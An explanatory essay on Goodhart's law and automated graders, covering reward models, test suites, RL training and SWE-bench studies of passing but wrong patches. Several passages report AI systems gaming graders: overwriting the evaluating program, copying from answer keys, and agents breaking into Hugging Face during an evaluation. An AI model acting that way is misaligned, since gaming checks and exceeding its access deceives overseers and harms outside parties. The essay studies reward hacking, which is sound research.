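# Whether automated evaluators relocate Goodhart's law to the grader

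## Goodhart's law and automated graders

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in the context of monetary policy, and others have since applied it to schools, hospitals and the management of science. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers now use programs for much of the checking that people used to do. An automated grader is a program that scores an AI system's work, and developers use the scores to select outputs or train the system. One argument, built on four premises, is that such graders merely move the problem, because a system optimized hard against a grader learns to produce what the grader accepts, which is not always correct.

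### From monetary targets to measures in general

In the early 1970s central banks wanted an intermediate quantity they could manage to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on some limited observations, without deeper analysis.

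Most people know a different wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997 in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. The idea in that general form goes back at least to Keith Hoskin's 1996 work on accountability.

Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and incomes, which an authority observes and then tries to exploit. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is about real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were gathered. Strathern's sentence leaves out the second quantity and the authority, so it applies easily to an exam mark or a benchmark score. It also leaves out "tend to", which makes it the stronger claim. Neither wording settles whether the true goal suffers.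 El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, therefore separate a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm.

### Four ways a proxy fails

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people want. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the goal G and the proxy M, and considers someone who cannot observe G and accepts only options whose M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimization destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had earlier illustrated with basketball in *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

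The regressional kind is the simplest. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, then choosing a high proxy value also means choosing a lucky draw of the noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably be worse than the best professional, who stood only 6′3″. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when goal and noise are independent and normally distributed. Leaving out the averages, it is

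expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If the noise varies as much as the goal does, the fraction is one half, and an option that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average. The chooser will be disappointed but was still right to choose the highest-scoring option. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form of Goodhart's law as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

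Extremal failure happens when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might take up basketball because players are tall, but playing won't make them grow. Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims, such as aspiring professional players who might lie about their height.

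Gao and colleagues apply the scheme to AI using the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the examples a grader learned from, the grader may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps, which is extremal failure. If informative answers merely happen to be long, padding an answer raises its score without adding information, which is causal failure. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failure in their experiments because they judged their models too weak to manipulate a grader actively. In later experiments, however, models learned to overwrite the program that evaluated them, as reported in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors.

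### How a grader arrives at a score

Graders differ a good deal internally, but they have similar inputs and outputs. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) points out that graders built for training and metrics built for evaluation both take generated content as input and output a number for its quality, although the two research fields that build them seldom cite each other.

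A test suite is a list of inputs paired with the outputs that a correct program should produce. To grade code, a harness calls the submitted function on each input inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and compares the results with the expected outputs. In HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems, a solution counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test (*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, 2026). The number of tests is often small. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 9.6 per HumanEval problem in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports three per problem in MBPP, a set of 974 easier problems. Mathematics graders are often even simpler, extracting the final answer and comparing it with an answer key.

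A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model, add an output that gives a single number r, and fit it so that differences in r predict the choices. The usual formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues set it at the average score of the model before optimization. They also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models predicted preferences hardly better than chance. A fitted reward model will score any answer, including kinds of answer that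 nobody compared.

An AI judge needs no such fitting, because it is a general language model with instructions to grade. One sample instruction in *Graders*, OpenAI's guide to a service it is now retiring, is to give 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the meaning is somewhat similar, and 0 otherwise. The judge reads the reference and the answer, writes out its reasoning and returns a number. For open-ended work with no reference answer, developers can supply a rubric, a structured list of criteria. *Judging the Judges* (2026) explains that the judge's score against the rubric turns a vague preference into a number that training can use.

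A proof checker works on theorems and proofs written as code in a formal language such as Lean. The checker accepts a step only if the step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions and results already established, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) groups proof checkers with code execution as sources of a pass-or-fail signal. It notes that a model trained on this signal learns little from partial progress, because a nearly complete proof receives the same zero as nonsense.

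### Selecting outputs and training models

One of the two main ways developers use a grader's score is best-of-n selection, which leaves the model unchanged. The model generates n answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Raising n increases the optimization pressure.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. It attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Then the changed model tries again, over many rounds. When the score comes from a programmatic check, such as a test suite or an answer key, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization, draws a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an "advantage":

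advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation.

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training pushes the model towards the passing answers and away from the failing ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The grader's scores are the only information about the answers in the formula. As Gupta and Joshi note, the algorithm amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

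Both methods move the model's behaviour away from where it started, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) for the probability after optimization. Then

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In words: take an answer from the optimized model, ask how many times more likely it has become, take the logarithm, and average over such answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

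Developers often limit the divergence by adding a penalty for it to the training objective. The algorithm then maximizes the average score minus β times the divergence. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

For best-of-n, many papers compute the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. Similarly, with any pass-or-fail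 grader, if a share p of the model's answers pass, best-of-n can at most discard the rest. Each passing answer then becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p). The formula is close to the true divergence only when every answer is improbable and the scores have no ties.

Divergence is also a poor measure of optimization pressure across methods, though it works well within one method. Gao and colleagues found that it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, n, in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence for a comparable gain.

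### A function that passes its tests and is wrong

Liu and colleagues give a real example of a grader's mistake. A HumanEval problem asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's solution found the common elements and sorted them correctly, but its last line converted the sorted list into a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. Here are the results for three of the benchmark's own inputs and one that Liu and colleagues added.

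| Input lists | Correct output | Function's output | In the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4,3,2,8] and [] | [] | [] | yes |
| [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] | [2,3] | [2,3] | yes |
| [4,3,2,8] and [3,2,4] | [2,3,4] | [2,3,4] | yes |
| [6,8,1] and [6,8,1] | [1,6,8] | [8,1,6] | no |

The first three results are right by accident. Standard Python stores the integers in a small set by their remainder when divided by eight, so numbers from 0 to 7 come out in order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first. None of the three original cases has 8 in its answer.

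When the suite passes this function, it makes an accepted error, or false positive, because the function is wrong. A false rejection, or false negative, occurs when a grader fails correct work. A checker that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and OpenAI warns that exact matching under-rewards a model that submits 1 where the reference has 1.0. Test suites can also produce false rejections. Liu and colleagues point out that a capable model can interpret a vague task description sensibly and write code that then fails the tests.

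*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong work that the grader accepts. The false-negative rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. The chance that a piece of accepted work is wrong also depends on how much of the work was correct to begin with. For example, suppose a grader with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10% checks 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct. It accepts 90 correct programs and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the programs it accepts are wrong. Of the 865 it rejects, only 10 are correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such a grader one-sided, because users can trust its rejections but not its approvals, and found this pattern in all three types of grader it measured.

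To measure any of these rates, somebody has to choose a standard of correctness outside the grader. Gupta and Joshi use whatever the designer intends, usually a correct final answer. If the designer wanted valid reasoning instead, a correct answer reached through flawed steps would count as an accepted error.

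## The argument that the problem moves to the grader

A grader that makes occasional mistakes would be a minor problem if its mistakes stayed occasional. The argument that automated grading only moves Goodhart's law is that they don't, because optimization seeks them out. It has four premises:

1. Graders accept some wrong work.
2. Optimization selects such work, because the grader rewards it exactly as it rewards correct work.
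3. With more optimization, true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising.
4. Graders do not improve fast enough to prevent this.

If all four hold, a developer who replaces a human checker with a program still has a proxy, and the AI system now optimizes against the program.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on why models learn to score well in unwanted ways, makes nearly this argument. A checker that compares final answers gives the same reward whether the AI system worked out the answer or copied it from an answer key. Developers can add a reward model and a monitor that reads the system's reasoning, but the system then optimizes the combined score, which is also imperfect. The essay predicts that human efforts to patch these flaws will eventually fail, because longer and more complex tasks offer more ways to cheat and because optimization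 pressure is growing exponentially.

People draw conclusions of different strength from this argument. The weak conclusion is that some gap remains between what the grader accepts and what is correct. It requires premise 1 and enough of premise 2 that optimization doesn't happen to avoid the errors the grader accepts. The middle conclusion, that optimization pressure widens the gap, also requires premise 3. The strong conclusion, that no feasible improvement closes the gap, requires the first three premises and a stronger version of the fourth, that every grader developers could feasibly build falls short, not only the current ones.

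The weak conclusion is compatible with automated grading working very well, since few people would worry about a grader that passed one wrong program in 10,000. Even the 2026 essay draws the strong conclusion only for unlimited optimization power, and acknowledges that this limit may be very far away. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The essay points out that any AI judge would have recognized this as bad, but the score did not reflect that judgement.

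### Paying for what can be measured

Economists found the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

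In their model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. The worker adds effort to a task until the cost of a little more effort equals the bonus it earns. If the tasks compete for the worker's time or attention, a bonus for one makes effort on the other more costly.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A teacher spends t₁ hours a week on basic skills and t₂ hours on reasoning, at a personal cost of

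C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂).

The product t₁t₂ makes the two tasks compete. The last term makes the first few hours enjoyable, so that the teacher does some work without any bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume. Setting marginal cost equal to the bonus gives two equations:

t₁ + ½t₂ − 6 = bonus per hour of basics

t₂ + ½t₁ − 6 = bonus per hour of reasoning.

Suppose an hour of basics is worth 1 to the school and an hour of reasoning is worth 3. The school can measure basics perfectly but at first cannot measure reasoning at all.

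| Bonus scheme | Hours on basics | Hours on reasoning | Hours on coaching | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 for basics only | 8 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 for each, fair measure of reasoning | 6 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 for each, measure open to coaching | 5 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

With a bonus for basics only, the teacher works ten hours instead of eight and doubles the measured output, yet the school is worse off. Each extra hour of basics displaces half an hour of reasoning, so the school gains 1 and loses 1.5. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus is slightly below zero, even though the measure of basics is perfect. If an hour of reasoning were worth less than 2, a positive bonus would benefit the school.

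They also prove a more extreme result about a building contractor who can shift attention freely between tasks, and whose care is essential to the job but isn't measured. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all the contractor's attention away from care, so the best contract is a fixed wage.

Now suppose a cheap program starts to mark essays for reasoning. If its marks are noisy but right on average, and the teacher doesn't mind risk, a bonus for both tasks raises the value to the school to 24, well above anything it could get before. An imperfect grader can therefore be a large improvement. But suppose the program also gives marks for certain stock phrases, and an hour of coaching students in them raises the mark 1.5 times as much as an hour of real teaching. If coaching is no more tiring, the teacher stops teaching reasoning altogether. The reasoning mark rises from 6 to 12, but the value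 to the school drops to 5.

If coaching raised the mark only 0.9 times as much as teaching, the teacher would not bother with it. So the outcome in this example depends on whether any way of raising the score takes less effort than doing the work, which is the question behind premise 2. Sometimes one takes very little effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to students in 1989 to improve a performance rating. They advise weaker incentives when a worker can manipulate the measure, to balance the waste against the genuine work that the bonus encourages. For an AI system, this would mean less optimization pressure.

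*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI. Let w be the true importance of a quality of the work, r the grader's weight on it, and λ the degree to which the grader drives the system's behaviour. The system behaves as if a graded quality had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an ungraded one only (1 − λ)w. Ungraded qualities have the lowest weight relative to their importance, so they get less effort than they should. This supports only the weak conclusion, because the comparison is with an ideal allocation of effort. A system with more resources could do better on every quality, graded or not, and still fall short of the ideal.

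Wang and Huang make a stronger claim about AI agents that use tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A budget of five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only about a tenth of the 5,050. This is a good reason to expect coverage to fall as tools are added. Wang and Huang infer that distortion must grow without bound, but this doesn't follow from their formula. If the grader covered nothing, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the allocation would be ideal, much as with the teacher on a fixed wage.

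They also deny that a single overall score avoids the problem, because one number carries so little information about thousands of qualities. That seems too quick. A single number that weighted every quality correctly would give the system the right incentive on all of them, so the difficulty is getting the weights right. They allow an exception when the evaluation covers every quality, which they think is possible in formal verification, where proof checkers are used.

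### When a proxy is safe to optimize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) specified precisely how good a proxy must be for optimizing it never to do harm. They call a proxy hackable if one policy (a rule for how a system acts in each situation) can have a higher expected proxy score than another but a lower expected true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward.

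In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Misjudging the rooms' values can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

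Even the safe proxies in this example are safe only if the robot chooses rooms with certainty. If the robot can act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a score of 0 and a true value of 1. A system that can vary its probabilities can trade a little of one outcome for a little of another, so the proxy has to weight every outcome correctly relative to the others.

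Skalse and colleagues proved this in general for finite environments. If a system can make any small change to its probabilities, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This holds even among only the policies that score close to the maximum. If the system has only a finite list of policies to choose from, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, though a designer might not know which one it is.

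The condition is very demanding, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only mistake is to overlook some excellent policy that the system would never find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem makes it very hard to deny that a learned grader misranks something, but how often training reaches the misranked cases is an empirical question.

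*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more loosely, relative to a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. If the teacher without a bonus is the base, both the bonus for basics and the bonus open to coaching produce hacking in this sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward function avoids hacking in this sense. But this standard is easy to meet, since a system that improves slightly and then stalls also meets it. The middle conclusion could be true of a proxy that is not hackable under this definition.

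### Is checking easier than producing?

The main counterargument is that graders have a built-in advantage. Jan Leike, then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation". His examples include football, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and smartphones, which are far easier to compare than to build. If the principle holds, people with AI assistance should be able to judge work by AI systems about as capable as their assistants, and those judgements can be used to train the systems on increasingly hard tasks.

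Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet two committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about 63% of them. Committees can also agree and both be wrong, since reviewers who share a blind spot will agree about the papers that exploit it.

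Leike names exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Work designed to deceive and code too dangerous to run may also be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. He accepts that any proxy for good alignment research "can be over-optimized", but expects some to be useful for a while. So he does not deny that graders accept wrong work, but he disagrees with premise 4 and, above all, with the strong conclusion.

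In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he limited the principle to "a lot of tasks that we care about". In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear standard of success, although his team at Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising them. He still thought that in many areas researchers could write a rubric, optimize against it and refine it until it was sufficiently hard to cheat.

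In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei makes the bolder claim that tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI", which he calls "verifier's law". He considers a task easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance. An answer key or a thorough set of tests takes effort to write, but each check then takes almost none.

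Wei's law and the argument about graders are compatible. Both start from the observation that AI systems get very good at whatever developers can measure. Wei's requirement that the verdict track quality closely comes close to assuming that premise 1 is false, and the law doesn't cover tasks where checking is fast and easy but often wrong. Easy checks also allow more attempts, which give a system more chances to exploit the grader's errors.

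The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that much of the intuition behind it comes from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, but NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

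A commenter on the post replied that the checker doesn't need to handle every program. If a submission doesn't obviously halt, the checker can say "try again". Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem fine to the checker but aren't. The commenter replied that once somebody finds a flaw, it is usually easy to confirm. Another participant objected that confirming one flaw is very different from showing that there are none.

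Rejecting whatever is hard to check is a sensible rule. It lets through fewer errors, but it also rejects more correct work, and it can't catch wrong work that looks easy to check. For example, the function in the previous section that returned a set instead of a sorted list was only a few lines long and passed every original test.

Wentworth gives everyday examples of this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which discusses his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He expects that if he looked closely at almost any object in his house, he would find that it could cheaply have been made better in ways he had never noticed. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. Several readers disagreed, and one said that closer study of popular products mostly turned up clever features, but neither side had counted how often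 each was the case.

The argument depends on how many errors get past a check that takes a given amount of effort, and whether that number grows when a system trains against the check. The slogan only compares the effort of checking with the effort of producing, and a check can take a hundredth of the effort of producing the work and still pass 5% of wrong work.

### Grading the grader

If a grader makes mistakes, developers can build a second grader to check its verdicts, and then a third to check the second. How much this helps depends on whether the graders make the same mistakes. Suppose that three graders each accept 10% of wrong work, and that a piece of work must pass all three. Only 0.1% of wrong work gets through if their errors are independent, but 10% does if their errors are identical. Now suppose that 2% of wrong work exploits a weakness common to all of them. Adding more graders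 of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 2%, and optimization will favour work that exploits the shared weakness.

There are reasons to expect AI graders to share weaknesses. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that research automated by one model, or by a few close relatives, would lose this protection. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* points out that a system in training can get endless feedback from a reward model, but the reward model's information about what people want comes only from a limited supply of labelled examples. Another grader trained on the same examples would lack much of the same information.

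A new grader can still add information without new labels, for instance by running code that the previous grader only read. It can also draw a person's attention to flaws. Leike cites an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, although the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. Wentworth is much more pessimistic about long chains of delegation, because he thinks someone who can't recognize good work will be no better at choosing whom to trust to recognize it.

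People who build automated theorem provers face the same regress. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes on checking such programs, considers having every system check the others' proofs and concludes, "Either they're all wrong or all right". It advises relying on a weak system that handles only small steps, because a simpler program is easier to trust. Each grader in a chain can likewise be simpler than the one it checks, until one is simple enough for a person to inspect. Even then, according to the notes, the only way out of the "cycle of doubt" is empirical checking.

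*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* proposes a way for an AI system to appeal when a task is impossible or its instructions are ambiguous. A cheap verifier decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to more expensive verifiers, and finally to a person. This uses human time well, but a verifier that is confident and wrong never passes the case on, so someone also has to audit a sample of the confident verdicts.

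## Code that passes its tests and is wrong

The first premise is that graders accept some wrong work. Software is a good place to check this because developers already use tests as graders, and anyone can rerun a disputed program. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix problems in real software projects, and from similar benchmarks.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

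Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks starts from an issue, a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The developers' fix, a set of changes to the code, serves as the reference patch. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see. One set fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch, so it checks whether the agent has fixed the problem. The other set passes with or without the reference patch, so it checks whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent's patch must pass every test in both sets.

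The word "Verified" refers to a screening by 93 software developers. They rated 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three people rating each task, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. The developers mainly judged whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could note in a free-text field that a test was easy to game, but they didn't systematically check for tests that accept wrong solutions.

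Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct patch. The developers wrote the tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, and had no reason to anticipate every other fix that somebody might try. Some of the code that a new patch affects may never run during the tests, and other code may run and give a wrong result that no test checks. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that the benchmark also runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, and leaves out the rest of the project's tests.

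One of their examples comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, the library's check for imaginary numbers gave the wrong answer, so a user who tried to create a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 got an error about imaginary coordinates. The reference patch corrected the check, while an agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The agent's patch removed the error and passed, but the library would now also accept a point whose coordinates really were imaginary. Even with both patches side by side, Wang and colleagues had to read the definitions of two other functions to see which patch was correct.

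### Comparing passing patches with the reference

Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches by three agents. They first ran all of each project's tests, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. Then they used a method called differential testing, in which they gave a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch and asked it for a test that would pass with one and fail with the other. After 20 repeat runs to remove unstable tests, they had such a test for 260 patches (29.6%).

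A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct, but they couldn't judge the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the correct behaviour. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are certainly wrong. Adding 23 patches that only the projects' own tests had exposed gives 97 of 877, or 11%, which is enough to inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

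Like the SymPy patch, half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Six more fixed only part of the problem.

*SWE-ABS* takes a more adversarial approach, in which a language model first writes extra tests for the lines of code that the reference patch affects, including lines that earlier tests never run. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that pass all the tests so far, and adds new tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 passing patches by the 30 top-ranked agents and rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The first set of extra tests alone exposed faulty solutions to 198 of the 500 tasks, and adding the tests based on deliberately wrong patches raised the number to 251.

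The method also lowered agents' scores on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The average drop was 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

Because the new tests derive from the reference patch, they may check for behaviour that the issue never mentioned. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where this had happened, and corrected the tests. Without those tasks, 15% of the patches still fail. Other cases are debatable. For example, one Django issue is about passing a database password through an environment variable, whose value has to be text. Twenty-five patches passed the original test but would crash if someone had set the password as a number, which a fix for this issue may or may not need to handle.

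Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked the *SWE-ABS* verdicts on 90 Django patches for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, a study in which AI reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. Of the 60 patches that the strengthened tests had rejected, they judged 8 correct, and of the 30 that had passed, they judged 3 wrong. That left 55 wrong patches, but for 32 of them the issue may not require the missing behaviour. If these patches were typical of the whole benchmark, counting only the clear cases would cut the 19.78% to roughly 7%. This is a crude extrapolation from one project, and it leaves out wrong patches that the strengthened tests also miss.

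### What maintainers would merge

The studies described so far rely heavily on the reference patch. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, instead had four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest released in September 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included the other 31 to check for false rejections.

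The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them not to mind if a patch lacked new tests, which made things easier for the agents.

Reviewers are not entirely consistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no such adjustment because the human patches pass all the tests.

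On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two figures imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged patches for about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment, though the averages suggest closer to four in ten.

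This calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which seems reasonable here. They looked at the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. The results also don't depend much on maintainers being fussy about final details. The gap was similar when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a bar that about 85% of the human patches reached.

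The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches matter more for the first premise. They could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because of its quality, for example if it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean the code is wrong, since code rejected for its quality may work perfectly well. METR's text doesn't give exact shares for each reason, but it describes how they changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more passing patches that failed at the core task. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

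In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of Azul notes that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and that code quality is partly a matter of opinion. The 24-point gap therefore overestimates how often passing code doesn't work. But the loss of quality is real for a project that has to maintain the code for years. The tests measure whether code works but not whether people can read it, much as the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers only some of a worker's tasks.

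METR calls the evidence that the gap widened as models improved weak, and the third premise shouldn't rest on it. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5, this could easily be chance. Among models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, it has the opposite sign.

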